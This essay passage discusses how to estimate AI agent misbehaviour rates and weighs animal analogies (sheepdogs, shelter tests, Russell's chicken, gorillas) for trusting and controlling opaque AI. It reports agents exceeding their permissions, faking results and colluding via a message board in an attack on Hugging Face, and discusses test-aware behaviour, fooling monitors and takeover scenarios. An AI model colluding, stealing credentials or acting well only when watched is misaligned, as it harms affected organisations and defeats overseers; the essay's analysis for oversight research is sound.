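A harm rate is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm, and the second number is often missing, even for cars. Between 2021 and 2024, cars run by Waymo's rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, compared with Waymo's 64. Cruise had the lower crash rate only if its cars drove more than about 32 million miles in that time. Teoh and colleagues could not compare the rates because only Waymo published suitable mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it does not report crash rates.

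Incident counts for AI agents usually come without the number of tasks the agents performed. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If the agents had performed a thousand tasks, 44 incidents would be alarming, but if they had performed a billion, the rate would be about one in 23 million, although some of the incidents could still be very serious. The count is also uncertain, because people only report the incidents they notice.

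Even with good data, the rate of misbehavior depends on what counts as an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, but kept the exact number secret. The share that joined the attack was 3.5% if it started 20,000 agents and 0.8% if it started 90,000. But most of the agents never found the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. An overseer who wants to know what an agent will do when other agents invite it to break the rules needs this last figure, which is roughly 25 to 120 times as high as the others.

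None of these percentages comes from independent trials. The agents copied and encouraged one another, so the 700 attackers are closer to one event than to 700. If OpenAI repeated the whole experiment, the number of attackers might be zero or several thousand, and a single run can't show which is more likely.

The total number of runs is known for the UK Institute's tests, so a rate can be calculated. Models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. But this is an average over seven models, and one of them took nearly all the unauthorised actions. The rate also applies only to agents with open internet access, weakened safeguards and a task that involves breaking into things, so it can't be used as an estimate for office tasks.

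After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the computers around it during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is encouraging, but an overseer also needs the starting rate to know how often attacks would still happen. A hundredfold reduction would leave one attack in 1,000 tasks if the starting rate were 10%, or one in 100,000 if it were 0.1%.

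### A narrow job and an open one

A driverless car meets new situations, but it can only steer, accelerate and brake, and it can't give itself new controls. The agents at OpenAI kept adding to what they could do. They found a way to send messages, then found other people's passwords, then gained control of machines outside the company. A tester can list the situations a driverless taxi is likely to meet in Phoenix and check that her sample includes enough of each, but she can't easily do this for an agent that creates many of its own situations.

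Other drivers react to a Waymo and sometimes behave badly around it, but they don't offer it better ways of reaching its destination. The agents got ideas, tools and assignments from one another, and their behaviour could change within hours. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. Even an accurate measurement of the agents' behaviour from the day before would have been badly out of date by that afternoon.

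A car crash is also hard to miss. It leaves damage and often an injured person, and American law requires the company to report it. By contrast, Hugging Face noticed an intruder, but OpenAI did not know for a week that the intruder was its own agent. Researchers also know roughly how often people crash per million miles, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often employees with the same access as an agent exceed their authority per thousand tasks.

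Waymo changes its software too, so its record covers many versions. Earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found a similar figure, 68%, and take this as a sign that Waymo has stayed safe as it expanded. AI companies replace whole models every few months, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack no longer runs. Lessons from that model apply to its successors only if they share the traits that mattered in the attack, and METR could not establish which traits those were.

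Overseers could make an agent's job more like a driverless taxi's. Suppose a company used an agent only to match invoices with orders, let it read two databases and write to one, and kept the log on a machine the agent couldn't reach. The company could then define an error, count the invoices, and compare the agent with its own clerks. After 300,000 invoices without a serious error, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors below one in 100,000, provided the invoices were independent and the model stayed the same. Nobody would have to know how the agent matched them. If the company later gave the same agent access to email and a bank account, most of that record would no longer apply.

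## Animal handlers, pets and livestock as models of trust

A company that gives an AI agent a narrow job and checks its results treats it somewhat the way a shepherd treats a sheepdog. The shepherd knows how the dog behaves around sheep but not how it thinks, and she shuts the gate to the road. In *What a dog can teach you about the dangers of AI*, the management scholar Silberzahn concludes that AI doesn't have to be explainable to be useful. He argues that if our ancestors had insisted on understanding dogs, they would have had to do without them.

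People also reverse the comparison. If AI systems become far more capable than we are, we would be the animals, trusting minds we couldn't follow. The two versions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence because a shepherd chooses, trains and restrains her dog, while the dog has little control over her.

### The overseer as dog handler

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque AI should think of themselves as its handlers instead of its users. He writes mainly about the armed forces, where a mistake can kill bystanders and there may be no time to ask for an explanation.

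Wood begins with research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people mean several things by trust, including performance trust, which is confidence that someone or something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is confidence that they are sincere and ethical. An AI that reliably steers weapons into enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians deserves performance trust but not moral trust. Another system might hit fewer targets because it holds back when civilians are close. Which system is more trustworthy depends on what the army wants to trust it with.

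He thinks an opaque system could earn most of this trust. People can test whether it is capable, stays reliable when conditions change and shows restraint. Sincerity is harder to test, because developers can program a machine to show signs of it. This gap is bigger than he suggests, since a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass all the other checks.

Wood's handlers start work long before anyone deploys the system. They learn what data it trains on, watch its mistakes during training, and try to trick or break it. After a mission they help the technicians work out what went wrong. Wood compares two Labradors that have learned to fetch. The hunting dog will run straight at the object, while the guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Someone who knows how the dogs were trained can predict this difference without knowing anything about their brains.

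An army dog's handler decides when to take off the muzzle and is also responsible for what the dog does next. Wood wants the same rule for AI. A handler who thinks a strike would endanger too many civilians would have to refuse to carry it out. The rule would make it clear whom to blame and probably make handlers more careful, but it would prevent harm only if they can tell when the system is about to go wrong.

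Wood believes they often can, because familiarity gives people a feel for a machine or an animal that they can't put into words. He concedes in a footnote, however, that familiarity may build trust without making predictions more accurate, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. An overseer who trusts a system more but predicts it no better is worse off. People acquire this feel by making predictions and finding out whether they were right. A handler may see her dog lunge often enough to recognise the posture that comes before it, but she can't learn the warning signs of something that has never happened.

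He admits several other differences between dogs and AI:

- One fault in a networked system can affect many weapons at once.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems make them because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, so handlers have to look for different signs.
- A dog's mistake usually has a cause specific to the situation, while an AI's mistake is more often a symptom of a wider fault.
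- Handlers may become too attached. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a bomb-disposal robot.

For the last problem, Wood suggests that soldiers bond with the program and treat the machine it runs on as expendable.

The computer scientist Jones (2026) points out in *Taming AI* that even a familiar, well-trained dog may run into the road after a squirrel. Training is not enough at that moment, and the owner needs a lead. Jones compares such restraints to the control rods that limit what a nuclear reactor can do. He adds that restraints can fail too, as they did at Chernobyl.

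### Looking for the dangerous dog

Animal shelters must decide which dogs are safe to give to families, and they usually can't ask a handler who has known the dog for years. Many shelters use a temperament test, in which staff might pull a dog's food away with a plastic hand, or approach the dog with a toddler-sized doll, and see whether it growls or bites. Shelters may put down dogs that fail.

Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, argued that such tests cannot work well, because seriously dangerous dogs are rare. Suppose a shelter tests 1,000 dogs, and 13 of them would bite someone badly enough in the next year for the victim to see a doctor. The test catches 85% of the dangerous dogs and wrongly flags 15% of the others. It will flag 11 dangerous dogs and 148 harmless ones, so about 93% of the dogs that fail are harmless. In general, the chance that a flagged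 dog is dangerous is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of dogs that are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous dogs that the test catches, and *f* is the share of harmless dogs that it wrongly flags.

No shelter test has well-established values for *s* and *f*. Patronek and Bradley therefore borrowed some from tools that predict violence and other crime by people, and added a pair of values that they considered wildly optimistic. Extending their calculation to all combinations gives these chances that a flagged dog really has the problem:

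| Problem, and share of dogs with it | Test catches 92%, wrongly flags 64% | Catches 41%, wrongly flags 20% | Catches 85%, wrongly flags 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any threatening behaviour or bite (16%) | 22% | 28% | 52% |
| Any bite in a year (9%) | 12% | 17% | 36% |
| A bite that needs a doctor (1.3%) | 2% | 3% | 7% |

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison with a coin is misleading. A shelter that flipped a coin for each dog would flag about half of them, and only 16% of those would have the problem in the first row. A test that raises this to 52% gives the shelter useful information.

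Patronek and Bradley's range of accuracy may also be too pessimistic. They cite a study of 330 pet dogs in which one version of a test caught 67% of the aggressive dogs and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest. If a shelter could match that, 72% of the dogs it flagged would have the problem in the first row. It might not be able to, because the dogs in the study lived in settled homes, while a shelter dog has just lost its home and may growl out of fear. Patronek and Bradley disclose that they both worked for the National Canine Research Council, a subsidiary of an animal charity, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

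*Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?* (Clay, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) compared test results for 123 dogs from an Australian shelter with their new owners' reports a month later. Friendliness, fear and anxiety in the test predicted similar behaviour at home. Aggression did not, but the study couldn't test this properly because the shelter didn't rehome dogs that seemed aggressive. *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters* (Paterson, Phillips and colleagues, 2020), by several of the same researchers, defends the tests but also reports that they predict sociability better than problem behaviour.

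An American study that Patronek and Bradley describe had the same difficulty. The shelter had put down every dog that failed, so nobody could learn how many would have been harmless. Of the dogs that passed, 41% lunged, growled, snapped or bit within 13 months of adoption. Another survey found a similar rate of growling and snarling among ordinary dogs at veterinary clinics. An AI developer that withholds every model that fails its tests will likewise never learn how many it could have released safely.

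Nine shelters avoided this problem by dropping part of the test. Earlier research had shown that only about half the dogs that guarded their food in a shelter did so at home, so the shelters stopped testing for food guarding for two months. Clay and colleagues report in *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* (2018) that injuries to staff, volunteers and adopters were rare both with and without the test. The experiment was low-risk because a dog that guards its bowl seldom does much damage. Running the same experiment with tests of an AI model's willingness to sabotage a power station would be too dangerous.

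When a harm is rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose a monitor catches every attempt at sabotage by an AI agent and wrongly flags one honest task in 1,000. If one task in a million is sabotage, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. But a false alarm need not do much harm. A shelter may kill a dog because of one, while a company can pass the flagged task to a second monitor. If that monitor is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, only about one false alarm will remain for each real case, and a person could easily check both.

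### When the animal knows more than its handler

Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to cross the road if a car is coming, and a blind owner trusts her life to the dog's judgement. She can reasonably do this without being able to check the dog's decisions herself, because a sighted trainer has watched the dog at many crossings and could see whether it was right to refuse.

If an AI system became better than any person at some task, perhaps nobody could fill the sighted trainer's role. In some fields people could still check the result, as engineers can load-test a bridge they couldn't have designed. But if an AI recommends an economic policy whose effects take 20 years to appear, its overseers may lack both the expertise to judge the advice and the time to wait for the result.

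Physical control would also weaken as the machine's abilities approached the handler's, which was Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objection to the comparison with farm animals. Restraints that don't depend on cleverness, such as keeping the machine off the network altogether, would last longer. The handler would still be legally responsible for a system she could neither predict nor reliably stop.

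Dogs are better than people at getting people to love them. In Marginal Revolution's *The canine model of AGI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that very capable AI might do the same. Dogs got food and shelter by being friendly rather than by attacking people. Cowen expects the chatbots that please people most to spread, because people will recommend and buy them. People and chatbots would both benefit, though people might love their chatbots a little too much and spend too much money on them.

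Cowen is right to ask why so many people assume that cooperation would bring no gains. But his argument holds only while AI systems need human favour to spread, and Lo and Zhao's model shows how selection for helpfulness can disappear once the systems can look after themselves. Pleasing people is also different from helping them. Dogs have learned to beg for food that makes them fat, and language models can learn to flatter.

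### Russell's chicken

If people came to depend on AI as animals depend on their handlers, their position could resemble that of the chicken in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell was writing about induction, which is inferring from past cases to future ones. The chicken had learned to expect food whenever the man appeared and had never had a reason to expect anything else.

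Farmers usually kill meat chickens at about six weeks. On the evening of day 41, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system with a clean record would give a chicken a 41/42 chance, or about 98%, of surviving the next day, even if the farmer was going to kill it in the morning. The estimate rises with each day the chicken survives, so it is highest just before the chicken dies. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that the danger is the same every day, while the chicken was in no danger for 41 days and then certain to die.

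More days of food would not have told the chicken whether it was a pet, because people feed pets and livestock alike. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds according to how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other:

odds of being a pet afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if a pet) / P(evidence if livestock)

Suppose one chicken in 1,000 is a pet and the rest are raised for meat. Both kinds are equally likely to be fed regularly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that a chicken is a pet stay at 1 to 999 however long the feeding continues. Now suppose half of pet chickens get individual treatment from a vet at some point, but only one meat chicken in 10,000 does. Individual treatment multiplies the odds by 5,000, to about 5 to 1 in favour of the chicken being a pet.

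A cleverer chicken could have checked what happened to last year's chickens, or whether the yard contained any old hens that no longer laid eggs. Such evidence shows how the farmer treats a chicken that isn't worth its feed. Russell's example shows that a long good record is worthless as evidence if a dangerous keeper would have produced the same record. It doesn't prove that trust requires mechanistic understanding, because the chicken could have used the other evidence without knowing how a human brain works.

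A farmer has no reason to deceive his chickens, however, so a chicken could treat old hens in the yard as good evidence that he lets hens grow old. A capable AI might work out what evidence its overseers were looking for and supply it, which is partly why Amodei also wants evidence from inside the system.

### The choice of animal

People have treated different animals very differently, so a writer can reach almost any conclusion by choosing the right one:

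| Animal | What people did | Approximate numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pet dogs in the United States | Housed them and paid for their medical care | 80 to 90 million alive; shelters put down a few hundred thousand a year |
| Meat chickens in the United States | Fed them, then killed them at six or seven weeks | More than 9 billion killed a year |
| Horses and mules in the United States | Worked them until tractors and lorries were cheaper | 26 million around 1920, 3 million by 1960 |
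| American bison | Hunted them and took over their land | At least 30 million before 1800, under 1,000 by 1890 |

We can't estimate how likely an AI is to treat people as pets from the share of animals that are pets, because nobody picks AI systems at random from a list of farmers and dog owners. That share also depends on what we count, even when each count is accurate. If we consider only American dogs and meat chickens, dogs are one of the two species, which suggests 50%. But about 1.2 billion of the chickens are alive on any given day, so dogs are about 7% of the living animals. If we count every animal alive at some point during a year, dogs are only about 1%, because most of the chickens die within weeks and others replace them.

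Analogies can show that something is possible. People look after dogs, so a more intelligent species can look after a less intelligent one. But a farmer may feed a chicken for years and then kill it, which shows that a long period of good treatment doesn't guarantee more. To estimate how likely either outcome is with AI, we would have to know which features of the relationship determine how it turns out and whether AI will share them.

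### Ants, gorillas and mothers

People don't trade with ants, and some writers infer that a superintelligent AI wouldn't trade with people. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, disputes this inference in her essay *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023). Ants could do useful things for us, such as cleaning and repairing places we can't reach, or just staying out of our kitchens. The main reason we don't make such deals is that we can't talk to ants. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't prevent an AI from trading with us.

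Grace's reply undermines the comparison with ants, but being able to communicate doesn't guarantee a good deal. Colonial governments could talk to the people whose land they took. American horses could still pull a plough in 1960, but keeping a horse takes land and feed. If its work is worth $5 a day and its keep costs $6, the farmer is better off without it. People might be in the same position if an AI that controlled the economy could use the land and energy they need more profitably. They have advantages that horses lacked, including laws, property and votes, but these help only as long as somebody can enforce them.

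In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what instructions the ants could have given. He answers with seven imaginary memoirs. In one, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when a plague wipes out colonies. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release them beside ant hills. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they couldn't have imagined it.

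More careful instructions also have drawbacks. If humans may only give the ants information, they can't explain a fungus to them. If they may only do things that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide. In the last memoir, a council debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and its engineers build spaceships for them. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer.

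These stories concern a problem that remains even if an AI sincerely obeys its overseers. Even if the ants could read every human intention, they wouldn't understand what an anteater farm was, so knowing the mechanism wouldn't help them. The argument depends on how large the gap in understanding is, though, and people, unlike ants, can learn new concepts through language and teaching. Conitzer accepts that many researchers may have in mind an AI whose plans people could follow with a lot of effort and help, in which case the comparison with ants doesn't apply. But he suspects that some things would be permanently beyond us.

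In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell compares humans facing more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the line that led to humans and which now survive only if humans let them. He calls the question of whether people could keep control of such machines the gorilla problem. Since the mid-1990s, the number of Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo has fallen from about 17,000 to under 7,000 because of war, hunting and mining. Over a slightly longer period, mountain gorillas increased from about 250 to over 1,000, with guards and vets to protect them. Gorillas had no control over either outcome, so the comparison illustrates dependence well, but it doesn't show how the dependence will end.

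Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, offered the more hopeful comparison of a mother and her baby at a conference in August 2025. He said it was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He wanted developers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than they were.

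The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought Hinton's proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem, and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, considered it a simplified version of his own proposal to build fixed objectives and restraints into AI systems. It's also unclear how much control babies have. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night but can't stop her moving to another country. Most babies eventually take charge of their own lives, while Hinton's arrangement might keep people dependent for good.

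*Are We Their Chimps?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, makes a related prediction that a sufficiently capable AI will identify with people as its forerunners and want to preserve them. The post mentions Jane Goodall, who devoted her life to chimpanzees. Readers replied that most people, including very intelligent ones, care much more about other things and would sacrifice chimpanzees' interests for them. An intelligent being can therefore care about a less intelligent relative, as Goodall did, but intelligence alone doesn't make this likely. Hinton's position is easier to defend because he doesn't expect care to arise by itself and wants developers to build it in. But they would have to know how to do that and how to tell whether they had succeeded.

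### Dogs did not design people

Another reader of the post objected that people will build superintelligent AI, whereas chimpanzees didn't build people. This is probably the most important difference between people's relationship to AI and these animals' relationship to people. Unlike a chicken with its farmer, developers can shape and select their AI systems, which is why Boudry expects AI to turn out more like a dog than a wolf.

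To see how much the power to choose is worth, suppose chickens could choose their farmers. Of 100 candidates, half keep chickens as pets and half sell them for meat. The chickens try each one for a month and keep the ten who feed them best. Meat producers feed their chickens more to make them grow fast, so they may take all ten places. The chickens would then have freely chosen farmers who will kill them, because they judged by feeding, which good and bad farmers can both do well. They would have chosen well if they had asked what each candidate did with old hens.

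Developers have far better options than these chickens. They can test copies of a model in thousands of staged situations, including ones where the model would lose something by behaving well. They can also change the training and try again, restrict what the model can reach, and examine at least some of its internal activity. No animal has had these powers over the people it depends on, so the fate of chickens, horses or gorillas is weak evidence about what will happen to us.

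But people have these powers only while they are the ones designing the AI. Conitzer considers the possibility that people will build an AI that is not superintelligent but can build something that is. He expects that this AI would probably know about as little as we do about how the world looks to a superintelligence. The overseers would then be like chickens that had carefully chosen a good farmer and had to hope he would be as careful in choosing his successor.
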